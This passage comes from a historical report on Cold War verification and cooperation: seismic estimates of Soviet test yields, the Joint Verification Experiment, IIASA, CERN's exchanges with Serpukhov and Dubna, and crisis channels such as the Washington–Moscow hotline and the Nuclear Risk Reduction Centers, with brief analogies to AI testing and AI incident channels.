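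Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, could check Soviet yields without estimating the offset. Slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface lose little energy to hot rock deep underground, so a single formula works for explosions in hard rock almost anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. P waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and a separate calculation from their travel times put the offset at Semipalatinsk at 0.45.

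They also compared the two countries' weapons programmes. Without a correction, early Soviet testing seemed to include nothing between 10 and 14 kt, although the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon probably had a yield of about that size. With a correction of 0.45, the pattern looked much like the American one. This argument is weaker than the seismic ones because it assumes that both countries built bombs in much the same way. Their method also left some Soviet tests over the limit. Five of the largest still averaged about 175 kt, and Evernden and Marsh could only say they expected small errors in the formulas or differences in rock to explain this.

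The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the limit. Supporters outside government made the same claim, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). Officials had two main arguments against relying on seismologists.

One objection was that the method was too inaccurate. The usual figure was a "factor of two", which means that 95% of readings of a 150 kt explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kt. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might really have been as large as 300. That was possible, but van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of giving a reading of 150 or less. A country planning to cheat also can't choose which way the error will fall. If the errors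 are purely random, a 200 kt test has about one chance in five of reading 150 or less, and the chance of five such tests all doing so is less than one in 2,000.

A country that tests right up to the limit should also be expected to produce a few high readings. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kt. About the same number of American tests did when measured the same way.

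None of this helps with a systematic error, such as a wrong value of $a$, because such an error pushes every reading in the same direction. The better of the official arguments concerned this kind of error. Barker said that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions and were extrapolating from rock far away, and to a large extent they were. The remedy was calibration, which meant recording an explosion of known yield and fitting the constants to that site. The 1974 treaty provided for this by requiring each country to hand over the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted the measurements. Many experts also saw little value in Soviet figures that nobody could check.

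Van der Vink and Paine think the administration wanted the doubts to last. They argue that the institutions judging whether a test ban could be verified opposed one. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 American stations in the Soviet Union. The next year the administration told Congress that such stations "would serve no practical purpose", and in the same hearing complained that there was too little data. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote that some officials promoting the on-site method welcomed its limits, because time spent on it would delay a full ban.

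The two authors had a stake in the dispute. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that was running its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But the central technical finding, that Soviet yields were consistent with the limit, does not depend on them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, was one of the first groups to study the yields statistically, and it reached the same conclusion.

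### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The NRDC got American instruments to the Soviet test site before the US government did. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* ("Soviet-American project") reports that the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 28 May 1986 to place three American stations near Semipalatinsk, and that the two sides also agreed on Soviet stations in the United States. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, records that a team from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July. It was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

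Moscow agreed partly because having American scientists in Kazakhstan was good publicity. It had stopped testing in August 1985 and was trying to persuade Washington to do the same. Because of this pause, the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record until February 1987.

They could still learn how well the local rock carried waves. As part of the agreement, Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site. An instrument 255 km away clearly recorded one equal to about 10 tons of TNT, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time. Seismologists still disagreed about how well such results would apply to the rest of the country, and data from three stations couldn't settle the question.

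The political effect was probably larger than the scientific one. American officials could no longer argue that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign instruments on its soil. The Soviet Union had accepted one American station in 1979, but after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States withdrew the offer because of new controls on technology exports. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a longer programme with the Soviet Academy. By 1993 it had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union, and a comparable number in the United States were sending data to Russia.

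### A bomb each

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts work out the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or roughly 30%.

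CORRTEX also infers the yield from the movement of rock, although officials described it as a direct measurement. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the point where the cable is crushed can change a 150 kt result by about 50 kt. The result also depends on the period the analyst chooses. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kt in granite, readings taken over 4.5 milliseconds gave an average of 110 kt, while readings over 3.7 milliseconds gave 60 kt. Analysts knew to use the shorter period because they had experience of similar tests in that rock, but they had no such experience in Kazakhstan.

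Even so, CORRTEX could supply an independent measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield, which seismologists lacked. The Office of Technology Assessment recommended using it to calibrate seismic measurements at the Soviet test site. It estimated that seismic methods would then be about as accurate as CORRTEX, without requiring foreigners to attend every large test.

At their Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would set off a bomb at its own test site while the other measured it, and both would use the techniques that each side had proposed. This was a comparison in the metrologists' sense, except that the object measured was a nuclear explosion rather than something like a standard resistor. According to a White House statement from August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the experiment was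 meant to help the two sides agree on verification measures so that both could ratify the 1974 treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions.

The first bomb, Kearsarge, exploded in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. According to figures that reached the *Washington Post*, the American CORRTEX cables gave a yield of 155 to 163 kt, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet seismometers gave 140 kt, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS reported that the Americans' favourite method had caught an American "violation". The State Department replied that the test was within the limit. It may well have been, since a 30% measurement error easily covers the difference. Seismologists had already made the same argument about high readings of Soviet tests.

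The second explosion took place near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield at 113 kt by combining P-wave and surface-wave magnitudes, using calibration curves that seismologists had drawn up before the experiment. The US government refused to publish the official data from this test, though a Soviet minister reportedly said that Moscow did not object to publication.

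Scientists, technicians and observers from each country worked at the other's site, took their own measurements and discussed the results, but there were limits on what they could see. A file list at the US National Archives gives an idea of what the Americans handed over: timing results, a radar survey of the hole, five diskettes of data, inventories, an outline of a typical American test and a telephone directory. The same list includes a security briefing, a memo on "intrusiveness issues" and an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device". A cable that close to a bomb can pick up signals that reveal something about its design, so each side needed a way to let the other measure only the shock wave.

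Moscow also gave Washington the yields of five past tests, and in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. A Norwegian station had good records of Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, for four of the recent tests. All four fitted the published yields to within 30%, the accuracy the administration had claimed for CORRTEX. Four is a small sample, but these were large explosions at the site in dispute. CORRTEX was also about as accurate as promised. Pound and Kent (1990), in *Yield Determination Uncertainties Using the Strong-Shock Algorithm*, analysed 40 explosions for the US arms control agency and found an error of roughly 26% for yields above 40 kt.

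### A treaty that came into force too late

In February 1990 President Bush's administration dropped the word "likely" from its charge against Moscow, telling Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. In June the two governments signed new protocols that let each side measure the other's planned tests above 50 kt both at the site, with a cable method like CORRTEX, and on seismometers inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kt, each side could send inspectors to watch the other's preparations and take rock samples.

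The Senate approved the treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and they came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the rules that the two countries had taken 16 years to settle.

### Thirty-seven countries and the weather circuits

Meanwhile, a larger group of countries had been building a system to monitor a complete test ban, which did not yet exist. *GSETT 3* (Ringdal, 1994) dates the Group of Scientific Experts to 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. Its members did this mostly by running trials.

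The first experiment lasted from 15 October to 15 December 1984. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* records that 37 countries sent seismic reports over the circuits that weather services use to swap forecasts and observations. Centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the same reports and sent back lists of the events' locations. Relations between the superpowers were at a low point, a year after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Some participants were already well equipped. North and Basham (1985), in *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts (GSE)*, describe Canada's station at Glen Almond in Quebec, one of 19 in an existing network.

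The reports in that first trial gave readings, such as the time and size of a wave, but not the full recording. Anyone using a reading has to trust the person who took it, much as someone who sees only a model's score has to trust the tester. For its second trial, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, the group had countries exchange the full recordings, called waveforms, as well, so analysts at a data centre could take the readings again themselves. Thirty-four countries took part, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The third trial reached full scale on 1 January 1995 and sent all its data to one international data centre.

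By then the group needed far fewer stations than the experts of 1958 had wanted. A 1994 design for the third trial had about 20 arrays (clusters of instruments) and 30 single stations. Richards and Zavales expected it to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 or 3.5 across much of Eurasia and North America, considerably better than anyone in 1960 had expected from Penney's 170 posts.

When diplomats negotiated a comprehensive ban in the mid-1990s, they could build on a working seismic network. They added instruments to detect radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the ocean. Ringdal (1996) calls seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies and gives much of the credit to the group's work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and has still not come into force, but its stations, including some in Russia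 and the United States, send in data every day.

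## How did joint research institutes survive political breaks?

Each country in the seismic network ran its own stations, so a government that left removed only its own instruments. A joint research institute is more vulnerable to political breaks because its members share one staff and one budget and have to keep paying during disputes. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded near Vienna in 1972, lost its US government funding after ten years but is still running. Physicists in East and West instead kept separate laboratories and exchanged people and equipment under contract. Part of that arrangement ended in 2024.

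### An institute without governments

Advisers to President Lyndon Johnson proposed an East–West institute in 1966, as one of several ways to build contacts with the Soviet bloc. It would work on systems analysis, which means modelling a large problem, such as pollution or city traffic, to compare ways of dealing with it. McDonald (1998), who worked at the resulting institute, IIASA, tells the story mainly from American documents in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*. He finds that the two sides' aims happened to fit together, because the United States led the field and wanted to spread its methods, while Soviet planners wanted to learn them.

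The main obstacle was that the Soviet Union wanted other countries to treat East Germany as a state, which West Germany and the United States refused to do. In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German delegates stayed away from the first planning meeting, in Sussex. The negotiators solved this by making scientific organisations the members, rather than governments. An East German academy could then join alongside a West German one without either government recognising the other. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, with no visible effect on the talks.

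Twelve organisations signed the charter in London in October 1972, five from the Soviet bloc and seven from Western countries and Japan. The first director was an American, Howard Raiffa of Harvard. The council's chairman was Jermen Gvishiani, the chief Soviet negotiator and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The voting rules gave each side an effective veto, and the two superpowers each agreed to pay a third of the budget.

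The institute ended up at a neutral site partly by accident. American negotiators preferred London or Paris, and the American academics they consulted ranked Vienna very low. But France could match Austria's tax privileges only through a treaty between governments, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one while East Germany had a member in the institute. Austria was also cheaper.

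Raiffa expected spies, so IIASA did no confidential research. He kept no secret files and never locked his office. He also controlled hiring, which made it harder for governments to place their own people. He gave researchers fixed-term contracts because he could not tell which Eastern candidates would perform well. Eastern members and Japan wanted to approve publications in advance, but settled for a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. A Soviet deputy director still had to countersign every cheque but was often in Moscow, so the Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a separate fund to spend.

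### Models that both sides could use

The founders limited IIASA to peaceful subjects. Raiffa chose mostly long-range ones, where governments seemed less likely to interfere, and kept a group working purely on methods to fall back on if they did. The council was even more cautious, and in 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on models of deep-sea mining because governments were then negotiating the law of the sea.

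IIASA's best-known shared model is probably RAINS, which estimates how air pollution from one country falls as acid rain on others and what reducing that pollution would cost. From 1986, the UN Economic Commission for Europe used RAINS as the main scientific support for negotiations under a 1979 air pollution convention. Eastern and Western negotiators could therefore argue about targets using the same model.

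Some of the joint work was on statistical methods. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met at IIASA in 1981. They wrote at least 13 papers together there about populations made up of groups that differ from one another. In such a population the frailest people tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even though nobody has become healthier.

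IIASA also came close to setting an evaluation standard for computer models of the global economy and environment. One founder wanted the institute to build such models, but another strongly objected. As a compromise, IIASA built none of its own but held conferences where modellers had to document their work and sceptics could examine it.

### The American withdrawal

In 1981 the new Reagan administration proposed halving the international budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US research agency that paid the American dues to IIASA. The NSF decided to stop supporting IIASA, citing other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. The criticism of the research is hard to reconcile with outside reviews the NSF had commissioned in the 1970s, which found both weak and good projects but favoured continued support.

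Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration cut it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security. Congress deferred to the president on that point, though it doubted that the evidence showed a security problem.

Security had entered the discussion earlier than the public explanation suggested. In *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA*, a memo of 7 October 1981, the director of the National Science Foundation blamed "budget stringencies and other priorities". But he also acknowledged a classified memo about withdrawal that Richard Allen, Reagan's national security adviser, had sent to the secretary of state three weeks earlier.

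The same year, the British magazine *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it, resigned at once and went home.

Reagan gave his reasons in a March 1982 letter to Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. The letter is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* (1986). He mentioned the budget, then complained that Soviet and East European members used IIASA to reach Western scientists, techniques and data banks that Washington would not normally have opened to them, and gave nothing comparable in return. He also cited the espionage case and the repression in Poland, where the government had declared martial law three months earlier.

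The strength of the security case is still unclear. The National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership, reviewed the classified documents and concluded that it should remain a member. McDonald reports that some people thought the secret record fully justified the withdrawal, while others thought it was an embarrassment to US intelligence.

A 1986 assessment is more informative because it does not depend on anyone being a spy. According to a State Department summary, the analysts worried that IIASA's modelling could have military uses and that Soviet researchers might gain access to supercomputers through the institute. They thought IIASA's organisation and procedures made it impossible to keep the Soviets out. The Americans now objected to the same openness that had left spies with nothing to steal. The analysts saw one possible benefit for the United States, from Soviet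 strength in theoretical mathematics.

Because no government was a member, Reagan could end the funding without ending American membership. The National Academy of Sciences gave notice for the end of 1982. Raiffa and other former IIASA staff then found a replacement in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate body based in Massachusetts, which took over on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year from private sources, 57% of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982. (The environmental scientist Donella Meadows gave a higher figure, $2.3 million, for the US allocation that Reagan cancelled.)

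The Soviet Union nearly left as well, since it was hard to justify paying when the US government did not. Senior officials had already decided to withdraw, and no rule in IIASA's charter could have kept the country in. It stayed because Gvishiani lobbied his superior, Guri Marchuk, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief and soon the Soviet leader.

Some American public money slowly returned in the mid-1980s. Congress set aside $500,000 for IIASA projects in 1986, but the National Security Council rejected the first proposal in March 1987. Later grants went through after reviews that took 14 or 15 months each. By 1987 the American member was paying about half its dues, and most East European members had cut their hard-currency payments to match. IIASA's council therefore lowered the official contributions that year to what members were actually paying.

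In 1989 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences told Washington that it would leave IIASA unless the government restored full support. The White House memo *U.S. Participation in the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)* (January 1990) records President Bush's decision that the institute deserved support and raised no current security concerns. By then IIASA had changed its computer connections and let two American security experts inspect them. The recent fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe probably mattered more. Full US government funding resumed in 1992, according to the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

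### Accelerators on both sides

Particle physicists needed a common institute less, because they could visit one another's machines. Twelve European states founded CERN, the accelerator laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto report in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that in 1955 CERN turned down an informal Soviet proposal to join. Boris Vannikov, a senior Soviet nuclear official, then argued against joining at all, warning that paying for CERN's equipment would not guarantee access to it in the event of "possible complications".

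Eleven socialist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. Its planners intended from the start to exchange staff with CERN. In 1960 three Dubna physicists went to Geneva for six months, and two CERN researchers later went to Dubna.

The larger bargain concerned a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov. Accelerators drive particles to high energies, measured in billions of electronvolts (GeV), and smash them into a target. In October 1967 the Serpukhov machine reached a record 76 GeV, while CERN's most powerful accelerator could reach only 28. The two sides had signed an agreement that July, because CERN wanted access to the higher energies and Soviet physicists wanted Western instruments and the skill to use them.

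CERN supplied a particle separator, which picks out a single kind of particle from a mixed beam. Particles with the same momentum but different masses travel at slightly different speeds, so they reach a set of radio waves at different moments and the waves deflect them differently. Galjaev, Kotov and colleagues explain in *The High Energy Separated Beam and the RF-Separator for IHEP (Serpukhov)* that the separator worked only in short pulses. CERN therefore also supplied a system to eject the accelerator's protons in a short burst. Under a separate agreement, France built a large bubble chamber called Mirabelle, in which particles leave visible tracks in liquid hydrogen. It took more than three million pictures.

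Meanwhile, a joint team measured how likely various particles were to interact with protons. Below 30 GeV, their results matched earlier ones from CERN and the American laboratory at Brookhaven, which gave other physicists a reason to trust the team's readings at energies nobody had reached before. At these higher energies, the team found that particles called positive kaons became a few per cent more likely to interact as their energy rose. The CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) reports that physicists named this the "Serpukhov effect" and that later measurements at CERN and Fermilab, near Chicago, confirmed it.

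The equipment had to get past CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. Swiss officials let CERN declare its own shipments. That left 22 commercial components from six countries, some with limits on re-export. The European governments gave permission, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, so the Serpukhov staff had to find substitutes. Hof and colleagues describe no lasting damage to the project.

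American physicists were slower to get to Serpukhov, largely because Washington and Moscow each insisted on equal exchanges of specialists and information. Their first documented long stay was in 1970, when six Americans spent six months there. By then CERN, which had accepted a less equal exchange, had been working with the Soviets for a decade.

The terms of the exchange changed once the West had more powerful accelerators. Fermilab reached 200 GeV in March 1972, and CERN was building an accelerator designed for 300 GeV. When Soviet physicists asked to use it, CERN wanted them to contribute money and equipment. The two sides signed a new protocol in 1975. By then CERN had less scientific interest in Serpukhov, and CERN's managers kept the exchange going partly for its diplomatic value.

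### The break over Ukraine

CERN's cooperation with Moscow outlasted the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, but not Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That March the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. In December 2023 it decided not to renew the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, which would otherwise have continued automatically. It set end dates of 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

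About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked with CERN before the invasion, several hundred of them from Dubna, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). About 90 found posts elsewhere and could keep working with CERN. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had planned to provide. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

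Dubna was an exception. CERN (2022) classes it as an intergovernmental organisation, although Russia provides most of its funding. Its agreement with CERN was due to renew automatically in January 2025 unless one side gave six months' notice, and the Council chose not to end it. Dubna's separate legal status gave the Council grounds to treat it differently. The renewal clause alone does not explain why the agreement survived, because CERN's contracts with Russia normally had the same clause.

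Critics think that distinction is artificial. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, told Physics Today that Dubna collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. According to public records, 93% of its employees are from Russia. Supporters want to keep a channel open for later, but CERN allows no new joint projects and admits only Dubna scientists who were already involved. If those limits stay, the collaboration will shrink as people retire.

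CERN has meanwhile kept its Chinese partners. China News Service reported that in November 2026 it renewed a memorandum with a group of 25 Chinese universities and institutes. IIASA stopped being a two-bloc institute long ago. A Chinese organisation joined in 2002, the US National Academies resumed the American membership in 2003, and IIASA had members in both Russia and Ukraine when the war began.

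### Which designs held

Non-governmental membership saved the American place at IIASA only because the American Academy could turn to large private foundations for money. In Britain, the Royal Society withdrew in 1982, citing the American decision and a "lack of intellectual merit" in IIASA's research plans, though it later retracted the second reason. The Fellowship of Engineering agreed to replace it but could not raise the money, so British membership ended.

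IIASA also benefited from having many members, because it still had other income and colleagues in other countries who wanted the Americans to stay. But its funding formula was a weakness, because each superpower was supposed to provide a third of the budget, a far larger share than any state paid at the BIPM.

The balance between an American director and a Soviet chairman, together with a mutual veto, made the institute acceptable in 1972. But the veto could only block decisions, not make a member pay. A neutral location also gave limited protection. CERN's location in Switzerland made it easier to ship equipment to Serpukhov but did not stop its member governments from breaking with Russia, and Kreisky, the chancellor of neutral Austria, could not change Reagan's mind.

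Studying civilian subjects kept most military secrets out of IIASA, but its computers and modelling methods were as useful for weapons work as for studying forests. Any joint AI testing facility would have the same problem. CERN's agreement with Serpukhov was easier to defend because each side could name what it was getting. It was also easier to outgrow, and within about eight years CERN no longer needed the Soviet machine.

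## When did crisis hotlines and accident notices work, and when did they fail?

A crisis channel requires far less from rivals than a joint institute does. They need only working equipment and someone on each side who will answer, not a shared budget or staff. Even so, governments have several times failed to use these channels in the kind of emergency they built them for.

Diplomats class most of these arrangements as confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, uses the term for voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. She treats the planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing as one such measure. Most of the Cold War examples were signed agreements, so "non-binding" fits them only loosely, but none limited weapons.

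### The Washington–Moscow teletype

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no direct private line. They relied partly on intermediaries who met in bars and restaurants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985). Both governments had formally proposed a link earlier that year, but *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) records that the talks stalled until the crisis showed why a link mattered. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the link on 30 August.

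The negotiators chose text over a telephone for the hotline because a hasty remark or a bad translation could make a crisis worse, while a written message gave the other side time to think. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes the main circuit as a telegraph wire through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

The technical annex, reproduced in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, shows how closely the two sides had to cooperate. Each leader would write in his own language, so the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinters and received four English sets in return. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines. Each government prepared the tapes needed to decode its own messages and handed them over through the other's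 embassy. They took the technical settings from the recommendations of two international committees, one of which failed two years later to reach agreement on a colour television standard.

Each American hotline team at the Pentagon had an officer who translated, an enlisted translator and a teletype operator, as a former member explains in Vergun (2013), *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*. Around the clock, the Americans sent a test message every even hour and the Soviets every odd hour. The texts had to avoid politics, so the Pentagon sent the rules of golf and Moscow sent an account of 17th-century Russian hairstyles. The tests gave the translators practice and ensured that a broken cable, such as the one a Finnish farmer cut with his plough, would soon be noticed.

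### Six days in June 1967

Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the hotline during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 12 May 1967 the Soviet leadership passed Egypt false information that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt then sent its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Neither superpower used the hotline for more than three weeks while this happened. President Johnson and Premier Kosygin exchanged letters in late May, but through ordinary diplomatic channels.

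Kosygin sent his first hotline message on 5 June, hours after Israel attacked. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive message on the link. However, eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reports that a linguist who had worked on the machine remembered sending Moscow the official news of Kennedy's assassination. By 10 June the two leaders had exchanged 19 mostly short messages.

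On 6 June 1967, Johnson complained to Kosygin over the hotline that Soviet media were accusing American planes of joining Israel's attack, and told him "you know where our carriers are". Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean and found that the charge was false, and the Soviet press stopped repeating it. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats spent days rebutting a story that Moscow had already dropped.

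Two days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Johnson sent carrier planes to investigate. He used the hotline much as its designers had intended, telling Kosygin what the planes were doing before Soviet officers could mistake them for an intervention. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson that he had.

On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same machine to threaten "necessary actions", including military ones. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but made no counter-threat in his replies. The two leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours, and the fighting stopped. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed decisions in Washington. They add that the link was too fast for the rest of the diplomatic system. Moscow told a KGB officer to sound out an American official about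 how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the officer and the official met for lunch only after the leaders had finished their exchange.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was useful for sharing information but poor for negotiating. They could study only this crisis in detail because researchers cannot easily get the messages from the ten other known Cold War episodes.

### False alarms that nobody reported

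In the 1963 memorandum, the two governments said only that the link was for "time of emergency". In September 1971 they tried to define some emergencies in advance. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also notify the other immediately if missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with those systems. Each side must also notify the other before launching a missile that will cross its own borders in the other's direction. Urgent notices go over the hotline.

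The duty to report incidents and warnings applies only if the event "could create a risk" of nuclear war. The government that had the accident judges whether this condition is met, and it usually has good reasons to keep quiet.

In November 1979 a training scenario got into the live displays at the American missile-warning headquarters, and officers briefly saw what looked like a massive Soviet attack. Brezhnev complained to President Carter only after the story had reached the press. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and Washington seems to have learned of the episode only years later. Both were the sort of event that had worried the agreement's negotiators, although a lawyer could argue that neither met its condition. The side with the faulty system did not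 promptly tell the other in either case.

### Ships that met all the time

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet navy ships bumped one another, and each side's aircraft made mock attacks on the other's ships. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for such encounters. According to FAS, it bans simulated attacks and shining lights onto the bridges of the other side's ships. It also requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, but sets no figure in metres. Each side must give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

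During the first year, the two navies also worked out a set of signals so that captains could show each other what they were about to do without a common language. If something still went wrong, the aggrieved navy complained through the naval attaché in its capital, and delegations from both navies met once a year to review the cases.

The reviews continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States claimed that Soviet forces had broken the rules at least six times around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that this would let Moscow accuse the Americans of breaching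 the agreement, and argued that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later but skipped the lavish entertainment to show their displeasure, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Both navies kept the talks out of the press, which made it easier to admit faults. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when his side raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were well below the level of the 1960s. Lehman was giving his impressions of his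 own navy's programme, so they should be treated somewhat cautiously, but his admission that American pilots had also changed their habits makes them more believable.

Eleven more NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian officers were still holding the annual review in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2019 Statement*, 2019).

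### Centres that never close

In the early 1980s two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, wanted Washington and Moscow to run centres that would watch for nuclear incidents and help manage crises. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to a narrower version with no crisis management role. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes a centre in each capital, linked by satellite and identical fax machines. The centres exchange notices that other treaties require, in formats agreed beforehand, and officials from both meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

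The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) explains that technical staff run it 24 hours a day, translate incoming messages immediately and test the line every two hours. A typical notice needs no decision from a minister, because the treaty already requires it and specifies its contents.

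The agreement also lets either side send messages that no treaty requires, and this mattered on 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks, the United States put its forces on higher alert, which Russian officers might have read as preparation for war. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and say that it "is not directed at Russia".

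Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a failure in January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry in advance, but the notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's early-warning system. The officers detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs discussed for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Specialists disagree about how close he came to a decision. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible, but Gottemoeller is not a neutral judge of the centres because she helped negotiate several of the arms agreements they serve.

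Governments send far more notices when a treaty requires them. From 2017 to 2022, the American centre handled nearly 12,900 notices under New START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, and 26 under its two cybersecurity arrangements, one with Russia and the other with a group of more than 50 states. New START required a notice for specified changes to each side's forces, whereas governments could usually choose whether to report a cyber incident.

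### What changed after Chernobyl

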